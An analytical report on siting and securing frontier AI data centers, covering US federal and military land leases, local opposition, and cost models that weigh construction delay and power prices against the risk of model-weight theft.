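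The developer can at least limit how much work it loses. If it copies a checkpoint to another location every hour, a disaster destroys at most an hour of training. The SL5 draft would require physical media for copies that exceed its network limit, so a daily courier is more realistic. The developer could then lose up to about a day of training, or roughly $17 million of computing time at a campus like Stargate Abilene.

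A second training campus is most useful if it is large enough to continue the first campus's training run and is on a different power grid. Until it is needed, the operator can use it to train other models or for research.

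## Using government land and fast-track permits

A developer that wants a second campus on another power grid may be able to build it on government land. The US government has invited companies to build on nuclear sites and military bases, and Britain and China steer data centers toward areas they have chosen. Tenants on the US sites generally pay for everything they build, and those on Army bases may also have to supply backup power.

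### Two executive orders

President Biden signed the first order on January 14, 2025. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites for frontier AI data centers. Companies that leased the land would have had to follow security standards covering model weights.

President Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. The new order also offers federal land and makes leases of military land subject to "security and force protection considerations", but it doesn't mention model weights. A tenant's security duties therefore depend mostly on its lease.

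Building on federal land isn't necessarily faster than building on private land, because an agency normally has to study a project's environmental effects before leasing land for it. A project on private land may not need a federal study. Trump ordered agencies to let more projects skip the full study. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommended clear rules at the start, to reduce delays and the risk of lawsuits.

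Federal facilities are generally exempt from state permits unless Congress decides otherwise, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. A private tenant may not share this exemption. At Paducah, for example, Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement.

### Where the sites stand

The Energy Department named 16 candidate sites in April 2025. Solar Builder's *DOE ID's 16 federal sites for data center + energy infrastructure development* reports that the sites already had energy infrastructure and could get fast-track permits for new power plants. In July 2025 the department picked the first four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

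The department did not keep to its choice of four sites. In March 2026 it announced a project in Portsmouth, Ohio, which wasn't among them. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that in August the department turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah.

| Site | What is on offer or planned | Latest reported stage |
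|---|---|---|
| Paducah | 1.8-gigawatt campus | Developer selected in July 2026, with completion expected in 2031 |
| Portsmouth | Data center and power project | Department working to complete the lease in August 2026 |
| Savannah River | 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation | Lease negotiations with Amentum, an engineering contractor, announced in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Plots of 95 and 150 acres | Proposals turned down for now in August 2026 |
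| Fort Bliss, Texas | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations with the investment firm Carlyle, announced in March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations with CyrusOne, announced in March 2026 |
| Five Air Force bases | About 3,100 acres | Proposals due in November 2025 |
| Nine Army bases | Power plants, with optional data centers | Proposals due on January 18, 2027 |

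The original federal timetable was too optimistic. It called for construction to start by the end of 2025 and operations by the end of 2027, according to the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. The Paducah project should be complete in 2031, although some of it may open earlier, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

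The Savannah River project is also far from settled. The selection of Amentum isn't a lease award, and the project still has to pass safety and security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The site's power would come from natural gas at first and later from nuclear.

The Army expected the first part of Fort Bliss to operate in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and Dugway two years later, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. Neither deal was final when the Army announced it. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were in the same round of offers, which closed in February (U.S. Army, 2026). Both are on the new list of nine, perhaps because the Army didn't get a bid it liked.

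### What the military asks for in return

National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that, by law, leases of military land generally last up to five years and the military can revoke them. The head of the military branch can approve a longer term and give up the right to revoke the lease at will. A developer should insist on both before spending tens of billions of dollars on a campus it can't move.

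The Army offered 50-year terms in its first round, according to DefenseScoop, but its November 2026 request offers 25 years with a possible extension. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, reports that bidders in the first round had to plan for at least 100 megawatts of on-site power. In the new round, the Army will accept proposals for a power plant alone, but any data center must include a power plant.

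*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that a tenant must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a duty to keep the base running. The Army would prefer up to 90 days, according to *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (Holland & Knight, 2026), and new Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate for three months without outside supplies.

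If the outside supplies include gas, the tenant has to store fuel. A generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, so a base drawing 30 megawatts, for example, would need about 2.5 million liters for 14 days and 16 million for 90. The developer should find out whether the base takes priority if a generator fails, because that priority could leave the data center short of power during a long outage. The data center also needs its own batteries, because an hour without power would stop a training run.

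The Army's first choice is a data center that can handle classified work, and its second is a large AI facility. A building suitable for classified work might already meet some of the SL5 draft's construction rules. But the Army uses these preferences only to compare bids, so a winning bidder could still build an ordinary commercial data center.

### Who guards a private tenant

A tenant on a military base is still responsible for securing its own building, even though the base has a fence and guards. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that tenants must handle their own security, financing, permits and eventual demolition. Govly, which summarizes government contract notices, lists the same security duty in an earlier Army request for power plants at seven bases.

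The outer fence is still useful as one of the security layers that ICD 705 accepts, but it doesn't ensure a fast response. Fort Bliss covers more than a million acres, so a patrol could easily be too far away to meet the SL5 draft's five-minute limit. Unless the lease guarantees a response time, the developer needs its own guards near the data halls, and their authority to carry guns and use force may differ from that of the base's police.

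A data center on a base may also have neighbors who don't work for the government. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that data centers on Air Force land will mainly serve commercial customers. An AI developer that rents space from Carlyle or CyrusOne could therefore have unknown tenants in the next hall. Pine Bluff Arsenal and Tooele Army Depot, two of the nine bases in the latest round, already have private minerals companies as tenants.

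A data center on a former nuclear site may have cleanup crews and other companies as neighbors. The Associated Press reports that the cleanup at Paducah is expected to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. If the campus is completed in 2031, crews will be demolishing buildings and treating contaminated groundwater nearby for another 34 years. The Department of Energy also plans to supply some of the site's uranium waste to two companies that want to enrich it again. The developer should ask who vets these workers and whether they will use the same roads and gates as the campus.

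The government may retain ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights, as Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*. A lease should set out which officials may inspect, whether they need an escort and what they may copy.

### What RAND found at 31 sites

RAND's study of federal land compared 12 military sites with 17 Energy Department sites. Its cost model covers 31 locations, apparently these 29 and two private ones. For each, RAND estimated the present-value cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data center under four scenarios for generating the electricity.

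Present value converts future bills into today's money. In its usual form, it is

$$\text{present value} = C + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{F_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $C$ is the cost of building the energy supply, $F_t$ is the cost of running it in year $t$ and $r$ is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and investors expect. A high cost of capital makes future bills count for less.

RAND found that no site was cheapest under all conditions. Sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, while several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom. The rankings changed with the size of the data center and how its owner financed it.

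A made-up example shows why financing matters. Site A needs $5 billion of power equipment and then $500 million a year for 20 years. Site B needs $7 billion and then $300 million a year.

| Cost of capital | Site A | Site B | Cheaper site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.2 billion | $10.7 billion | B |
| 10% | $9.3 billion | $9.6 billion | A |

A data center's size can also change how sites rank on cost. A site with 300 megawatts of spare power might be the cheapest place for a 300-megawatt hall but an expensive one for a gigawatt if the extra power requires a new transmission line. A developer should therefore run such a model with its own plans and interest rate before relying on a published ranking.

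RAND found that nearly every federal site lacked enough generation for a gigawatt data center without major new infrastructure, and that at this scale, energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data center. Brookfield, the developer at Paducah, expects construction of the data center and power plant to take 30 percent of the $100 billion budget and computing equipment to take the rest. If energy infrastructure accounts for half of the construction cost, a site where it costs a fifth more would add $3 billion, or 3 percent, to the total budget.

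Like RAND's earlier framework, this model compares energy and leaves out espionage. The study did consider security in a workshop with 14 people from government and industry. The workshop included a "Day After" exercise, a RAND format in which participants face an imagined future crisis and then discuss how to prevent it. In this scenario, local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure at a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises.

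An exercise with 14 people can show that this is plausible but not how often it would happen. For example, a lawsuit could put drawings of the site into court records, or a protest could block a road that guards need. RAND recommends formal guidelines on who is responsible for security, which suggests the current arrangements aren't clear enough.

### Whether the public gains from giving up the land

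CNAS argued in May 2025 that data centers for powerful AI would become prime targets for theft and sabotage, and that Energy Department land offered a unique chance to protect them better. It wanted the department to develop controls stricter than commercial standards and work with its tenants on security research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024) had also called for stricter security than at conventional data centers. Both organizations worried that slow permits would push data centers abroad.

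The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, sees little justification for turning public land over to private companies. Its *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that the AI boom has no clear public benefit and that it is uncertain whether suppliers can reliably meet data centers' needs.

If Congress won't ban these projects, AI Now wants the data centers to be publicly owned and used for public research. It would also require monthly public reporting, payments to replace lost taxes, and local approval for data centers that use local resources. It would ban gas power, nuclear power, and diesel backup generators. These bans would rule out the plans for Paducah and Savannah River and make the Army's backup requirement much harder to meet.

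The Paducah site should create about 600 permanent jobs, or one for every $167 million of investment, which gives AI Now's objection some support. But if a hostile state would otherwise steal a dangerous model's weights, better security would also benefit people who never use the model.

That argument works only if the lease requires better security. The Energy Department's announcement about Paducah describes the power, water, fiber and jobs, but it doesn't describe any special protection for the computers. Until leases include such requirements, the security case for federal land depends mostly on what the government could do with it.

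### When residents refuse

The Center for Western Priorities' *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from March in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes these projects, but Cook cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which about three in five adults were also opposed, a sharp rise in roughly four months. Opposition was highest among people under 30.

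The developer also has to check local rules and pending proposals, because national polls don't predict what one county will do. Local governments commonly respond with a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals. Coweta County, Georgia, for example, stopped approving data centers for 180 days (AI Now Institute, 2026). Groton, Connecticut, had a yearlong moratorium and then banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, a small fraction of the size of even an older city data center.

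Building on federal land might avoid a zoning ban but not a shortage of grid capacity. AEP Ohio, a utility, had a moratorium on new data center connections until July 2025. During the moratorium, a developer could have leased federal land in the utility's service area and still been unable to connect a data center to the grid.

At Oak Ridge, the local rules depend on a site's exact location. The two counties that contain the city have adopted two-year moratoriums, but these don't apply inside the city, which has its own planning rules. The Energy Department hasn't linked its decision there to local opposition.

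Moving a data center to federal land can also leave a town with costs. In Boulder City, Nevada, where a data center may be built on federal instead of city land, officials told Heatmap that the city would still have to pay to connect water and sewage and to maintain the roads. A developer that offers to cover such costs may have better relations with its neighbors, which matters if it wants them to report suspicious activity.

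A data center campus on federal land could still cause disputes with private landowners many kilometers away if its power lines must cross their property. Utilities can often use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use with compensation. In Maryland, the company behind a planned 67-mile transmission line sued landowners in 2025 for access to survey their property. Planners wanted the line partly because of growing demand from data centers.

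Residents want more openness than a security team may like. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish the expected water use, power demand, noise and pollution, but keep fiber routes and guard positions confidential. The developer should also vet a second site before it announces the first, so that it has a vetted replacement if the county imposes a moratorium.

### Britain and China

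Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025. The zones offer help with planning permission and grid connections, and the government has looked mainly for sites that could get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. The first was Culham, near Oxford, on land belonging to the national fusion research agency. As in the United States, the government started with a research site it already controlled.

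Britain has also classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, which means they can get government support during a serious incident. The status applies to the whole sector, so a site can have it without passing a survey for hostile neighbors. Power and permission may come sooner in a growth zone, but developers should still do their own security checks.

China's "East Data, West Computing" program began in 2022 with eight hubs and ten data center clusters. Most demand is in crowded eastern cities, while western provinces have more land and renewable energy. The plan sends work that can tolerate delay, such as storing backups, to the west and keeps more urgent work in the east.

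One of China's main tests for data center sites is power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. China set limits of about 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west, and the US Army's target for data centers on nine of its bases is 1.15. The ratio measures wasted energy, not security. China's western hubs are farther from the coast, which makes them harder to reach with short-range weapons launched from ships, but anyone who gets into their network can attack them from anywhere.

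## Weighing security against cheap power and speed

The most secure site on a developer's list may open a year later than the others or have more expensive electricity. To choose a site, the developer has to express security, power and time in the same unit, most obviously dollars.

### The price of power and delay

A campus that draws a constant gigawatt uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. If one site's electricity costs $20 per megawatt-hour more than another's, the difference is about $175 million a year.

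Electricity is a small part of what it costs to run AI chips. Epoch AI modeled a typical 1-gigawatt data center owned by a large US cloud company and estimated a total cost of $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the cost of the chips and buildings. The model assumes that electricity costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour, that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. The electricity bill would then be about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total. The total would be $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

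A delay costs more because it affects the whole campus. To price it, the developer needs a value for a gigawatt-year, which is one gigawatt of computing capacity for one year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, when it had about 1.9 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). That is roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt-year.

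SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, gives higher figures. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, its analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that renting a gigawatt costs around $12 billion a year at ordinary prices, and up to $50 billion for a large cluster that is available soon. They also calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to its models.

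| Basis for the value of a gigawatt-year | Value | Cost of six months' delay | Delay that costs as much as one year of the $20 power premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of owning it | $8.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 7.5 days |
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue | $10.5 billion | $5.3 billion | 6 days |
| Ordinary rent | $12 billion | $6 billion | 5 days |
| Rent at short notice | $50 billion | $25 billion | 31 hours |
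| Possible sales of model access | $100 billion | $50 billion | 15 hours |

The $100 billion figure comes from a simulation of chips that run paid work all the time. It is about ten times what OpenAI earned per gigawatt in 2025, partly because a developer also uses its chips for training and research.

Real contracts lend some support to the $50 billion figure. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google three and four times as much per megawatt as competitors do. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the computing in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX expected to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by then. Even if Anthropic rented all 3 gigawatts, it would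 be paying over $12 billion per gigawatt-year. The real price must be higher, because SpaceX uses some of its chips itself.

A value of $10 billion a year is therefore cautious for a company that is short of computing. At that value, a six-month delay costs $5 billion, and the power premium would take more than 28 years to add up to that much.

A delay costs less if it also postpones spending. A developer that hasn't bought its chips yet can pay for them later, and may get better ones. If a gigawatt-year rents for $12 billion and costs $8.5 billion to provide, a year's delay to one gigawatt costs the developer only the $3.5 billion difference. A six-month delay then costs $1.75 billion, which is still as much as ten years of the power premium.

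Because the premium recurs every year while the delay happens once, the fair comparison uses present value. The delay, in years, that costs as much as the premium is

$$D = \frac{a\,C}{V}$$

where $C$ is the yearly premium, $V$ is the value of a gigawatt-year and $a$ turns a yearly payment into a single sum today. For 15 years at a 10 percent cost of capital, $a$ is about 7.6. With $V$ at $10 billion, the break-even delay is 49 days. With $V$ at $3.5 billion, it is about four and a half months.

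Delay usually matters more than the price of power because sites' opening dates often differ by a year or more. But opening only three weeks sooner doesn't justify paying an extra $20 per megawatt-hour for 15 years.

### When extra security repays its cost

Suppose a more secure site costs $C$ more per year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious loss by $\Delta p$. The extra cost is worth paying if the loss $L$ is large enough:

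$$L > \frac{C}{\Delta p}$$

If the premium is $175 million and the site cuts the chance of a loss by one percentage point, that loss has to exceed $17.5 billion for the premium to be worth paying. The table varies both inputs. Its last row converts the $5 billion cost of a six-month delay into a yearly cost by spreading it over 15 years at 10 percent.

| Yearly cost of the more secure site | Cuts the chance by 0.1 points | By 0.5 points | By 1 point | By 5 points |
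|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| $175 million ($20 more per megawatt-hour) | $175 billion | $35 billion | $17.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $660 million (six months' delay) | $660 billion | $132 billion | $66 billion | $13 billion |

For physical damage, the developer can compare these thresholds with the price of the campus. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. A $17.5 billion loss would be 40 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. Some earthquakes or military attacks might cause a loss that large, but most fires, floods and acts of sabotage wouldn't.

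Theft is harder to weigh because nobody can measure how far a better location reduces it, but the developer can set an upper limit. If it estimates a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, and three-quarters of that comes from remote hacking that would work equally well anywhere, a better location can remove at most 0.5 percentage points. Even then, the power premium would be worth paying only if a theft would cost at least $35 billion. The same money might reduce the risk more if spent on network security.

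The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $3 billion in lost business and the public $30 billion, perhaps because criminals use the model for cyberattacks. Cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $30 million a year to the developer and $330 million a year to the developer and the public combined. The public would want the developer to pay the $175 million premium, but the developer would lose $145 million a year by doing so.

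Developers know this kind of harm is possible. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or replicate AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But a company's shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage a stolen model does. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost government contracts would make the developer bear some of the losses, but probably not most of them.

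The government could close the gap by offering developers faster construction in exchange for stronger security. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes "Special Compute Zones" in which the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and developers would have to invest in security in return. IFP would put the zones where building can be quick, including on some federal land. In the example above, the developer needs $145 million a year to break even, which has a present value of about $1.1 billion. At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, a permit that opened the campus 40 days sooner would be worth that much. The deal works only if the government can check that the developer makes the promised security investments after getting the permit.

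Break-even analysis becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. For someone who believes a stolen model could do $10 trillion of damage, cutting the annual chance of theft by 0.01 percentage points justifies spending $1 billion a year. For someone who puts the damage at $10 billion, the same reduction justifies only $1 million. No historical record can settle which estimate is right, which is a good reason to use break-even calculations only for sites that have passed the gates.

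### How developers say they chose

OpenAI has published the most about its criteria. In January 2025 it asked for proposals to provide land and power for Stargate. Its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects* lists four criteria: technical feasibility (which includes speed to market), commercial viability, risk mitigation, and community benefits. Each bidder's one-page summary had to state how much power would be available in the first quarters of 2027 and 2028.

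Some of the questions are relevant to security. Bidders had to describe how they would reduce flood and fire risk, coordinate with at least two major fiber suppliers, and say who would own the land, power plant, substation, building and computers. But they didn't have to say whether the two suppliers use separate routes. The document also doesn't mention espionage, theft, guards or neighboring buildings, and its questions about staff cover recruiting enough people but not vetting them.

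OpenAI may have considered these risks without saying so publicly. In the document, it promised bidders further technical requirements later, and a company has good reason not to publish its security criteria. But the published timetable left little time for a security survey. Final responses were due on March 10, the shortlist on March 21 and the selection on April 11. The 11 days before the shortlist were too few to trace the owners of the land around hundreds of sites.

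In August 2025, SoftBank's finance chief admitted that problems with choosing sites and coordinating the partners had put Stargate behind schedule, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). OpenAI announced five more sites the next month and said that it, Oracle and SoftBank had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states. eWeek's *OpenAI Stargate Builds the Power Backbone for AI*, citing CNBC, gives a later count of about 800 proposals and 20 finalists, and reports that executives cared less about tax breaks than about local support and whether the power supply could grow. A team could survey the neighbors of 20 finalist sites while the lawyers negotiated, without adding to the delay.

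xAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable list, so its reasons for choosing Memphis are largely a matter of inference. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say it built the first 300 megawatts there in 122 days and 200 megawatts of a second campus in six months, both by converting existing buildings. It put a gas plant for the second campus about a kilometer away, across the state border in Mississippi, which the analysts say was meant to avoid permitting. The plant grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July. Quartz (2026) reports that Epoch AI projected the second campus would take 12 months to reach gigawatt scale, the fastest of five such projects.

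These choices are strong evidence that xAI put speed first. They are weaker evidence about how it treated security or the earthquake risk near Memphis, because a company can check a risk quickly and decide to accept it.

Anthropic's published requests to the government are only indirect evidence of its priorities. In July 2025 it asked for faster permits, new transmission lines and quicker grid connections for training sites. It also wanted developers to have the option of using federal land "when doing so aids permitting", which is an argument about speed. Anthropic has also urged the government to work on security standards for AI clusters, but mostly separately from its infrastructure requests.

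When Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centers, it said it had chosen the builder Fluidstack for its agility and its ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it is expanding abroad to depend less on one country, since most of its data centers are in the United States and exposed to local moratoriums and power failures there (summarized in TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*). Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the prospectus also includes plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centers. Owning a site would let it set security requirements before anyone buys the land.

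All three companies care about speed, but developers can be wrong about which sites are fast. Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as work began on Stargate Abilene. New Carlisle uses grid power, while Abilene relied partly on its own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times as much capacity as Abilene. This is a reason to be cautious about paying extra for a promised opening date, although one pair of campuses doesn't prove that grid power is faster.

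### Comparing three invented sites

Suppose a developer wants a 1-gigawatt training site that meets the SL5 draft, and has three offers. All the figures here are invented.

| | Fast private site | Federal site | Remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens in | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| Electricity per megawatt-hour | $80 | $70 | $48 |
| Yearly chance of a serious loss | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Problem with the offer | A public road crosses the cable route between the halls | The base's patrols take 12 minutes to arrive | The nearest deputies are 40 minutes away |

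The developer first checks each site against the gates in its table of requirements. All three sites have enough power and room for a fence, and the developer can identify their neighbors. But each site fails one gate as offered. The private site fails because the developer doesn't control the whole cable route, and the other two fail because guards can't arrive within five minutes.

The developer then tries to fix each problem before signing anything. The county agrees to close the road and sell the land under it. The federal agency agrees to a lease that includes a guard post beside the halls. At the remote site, the developer would have to hire its own guards for $17.5 million a year, which adds $2 per megawatt-hour and brings the effective price to $50. If the county had refused to close the road, the developer would have rejected the private site, even though it opens first.

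All three sites now pass, and the developer scores them out of 10. It set the scales before seeing the offers so that it wouldn't skew the scores toward a favorite. A site loses one point for every two months after month 12, one point for every $5 above $50, and three points for each percentage point of yearly risk.

| Score | Fast private site | Federal site | Remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
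| Power price | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Security | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for speed, power and security | Fast private site | Federal site | Remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | **8.5** | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| 40%, 10%, 50% | 4.9 | 4.5 | **5.8** |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 3.1 | **5.7** | 5.2 |

If the weight on power stays at 10 percent, the private site ranks first until the weight on security reaches 35 percent. The remote site ranks first from there to about 64 percent, and the federal site ranks first above that.

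A committee should weight each criterion by what a point is worth in dollars, rather than argue over whether security deserves 30 percent or 40. One point of speed is two months, worth about $1.7 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt-year. One point of power price is $5 per megawatt-hour, which has a present value of about $330 million over 15 years, so speed should get five times the weight of power. One point of security is a third of a percentage point of yearly risk. A committee that gives security the same weight as speed is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that the loss would be about $66 billion.

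The developer can skip the points and compare the sites in dollars. Each site's extra cost is approximately

$$VD + a\,(C + pL)$$

where $D$ is how many years later it opens than the private site, $C$ is its yearly power cost above the cheapest site's, $p$ is its yearly chance of a serious loss and $L$ is the size of that loss. The other symbols are the same as before. The table gives the range of losses for which each site is cheapest.

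| Value of a gigawatt-year | Fast private site is cheapest | Remote site is cheapest | Federal site is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | Never | Below $64 billion | Above $64 billion |
| $10 billion | Below $39 billion | $39 billion to $149 billion | Above $149 billion |
| $50 billion | Below $302 billion | $302 billion to $675 billion | Above $675 billion |

A developer that counts only its own losses and urgently needs computing power will choose the private site. If it also counted a large harm to the public, or could postpone buying its chips, it might choose one of the others. RAND's cost model for federal sites couldn't show this because it covers only energy costs.

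The opening dates matter just as much. In 2026 Oracle cited force majeure, a contract term that excuses a company for events beyond its control, at a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI. Regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups had complicated its efforts to get power, according to Raimonde in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. If the private site in the example had a one-in-three chance of opening a year late, its expected delay would be four months, which would cost $3.3 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt-year. If the remote site opened on time, it would then be cheaper whatever the size of the loss.

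### Errors that change the ranking

Most mistakes in these comparisons favor the site the business team already wants. An outside reviewer can often spot them without knowing much about security.

| Error | How to spot it | What it usually favors |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides a failed gate | The winning site has an unacceptable result in one row | Cheap or fast sites |
| Double counting | Several scores rise and fall together because they measure the same thing | Whatever gets counted twice |
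| False precision | A small change in one estimate changes the winner | Either site, more or less at random |
| Security review after the lease | The review is dated later than the lease, and every problem has a "mitigation" | The site the company has already paid for |
| Promised dates treated as certain | Every site has one opening date and no range | Sites with optimistic sellers |
| Public harm left out | The estimated loss includes only the company's own costs | Cheap or fast sites |

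The remote site shows how an average can hide a failed gate. Without the extra guards, its power would cost $2 less, so an assessor who forgot the gate would rate the site slightly higher than one who included the cost of meeting it.

Site scores can easily count the benefits of empty land more than once. A wide buffer means fewer neighbors, weaker radio signals at the fence and fewer places from which someone could watch the gate. An assessor who gives separate points for all three triples the weight of one fact. Speed is also double counted if early power earns points for both feasibility and revenue. To see how much the overlap matters, an assessor can remove one of the overlapping scores and check whether the ranking changes.

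To test for false precision, the developer can move each uncertain score up and down and recalculate. With weights of 40, 10 and 50 percent, the remote site beats the private one by 5.8 to 4.9. It would still win, at 5.3, if its security score were one point lower, but would lose, at 4.8, if that score were two points lower. The developer should therefore spend its remaining time checking the remote site's security rather than refining the estimate of its power price.

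A late security review is the hardest error to correct, because a company that rejects the site at that point loses its deposit, its place in the queue for power and perhaps months of time. At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, each month of delay costs $830 million per gigawatt. A developer that can't finish the review before a competitor takes the land can buy an option on it or make the lease conditional on the review. Either would probably cost far less than a month's delay.

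### When to reassess a site

The comparison can go out of date before the campus opens. The developer should decide in advance which events require a new assessment, because the people running a project that is behind schedule will be reluctant to call for one.

| Trigger | What to recalculate |
|---|---|
| A nearby plot gets a new owner or tenant | What the newcomer could see or reach, and who can give it orders |
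| The landlord, operator, utility or a major lender changes hands | Who now has keys, records or a right to take over the building |
| A hostile state threatens such sites, or a war starts within range | The chance of an attack, and whether insurance still covers it |
| The developer plans to move a more capable model to the site | Whether the site still passes the gates for that model |
| The promised date for power slips by more than a few months | The cost of delay, and whether a rejected site would now open sooner |
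| The market price of computing changes sharply | The value of a gigawatt-year |
| The developer opens another site | What the two sites share, and how many copies of the weights exist |
| A law, permit or export license changes | The gates that depend on it |

The price of computing belongs on the list because much of the case for speed depends on it. In the example, the private site is cheapest for losses up to $302 billion when a gigawatt-year is worth $50 billion, but only up to $39 billion when it is worth $10 billion. If a developer accepts a weaker site during a shortage and the price falls within two years, the time saved may no longer justify the risk from the site's neighbors.

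A tenant can also use its contract to decide when to reassess a site. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have initial periods ending in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. A tenant with such a contract should finish its reassessment before the initial period ends, so that it is ready when it gains the right to leave. It also needs a plan in case the landlord cancels, since 90 days is too short to build a replacement.

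A reassessment after opening will seldom justify abandoning a campus. Suppose a new neighbor raises the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point, and moving would leave a gigawatt idle for six months and cost $5 billion. Moving is worthwhile only if the theft would cost more than about $66 billion. Buying out the neighbor, adding guards or moving the most sensitive model to another site could remove much of the new risk for far less. If none of those is possible and the site now fails a gate for the model it holds, the developer should take the model off the site, even if the chips must then be used for less valuable work.
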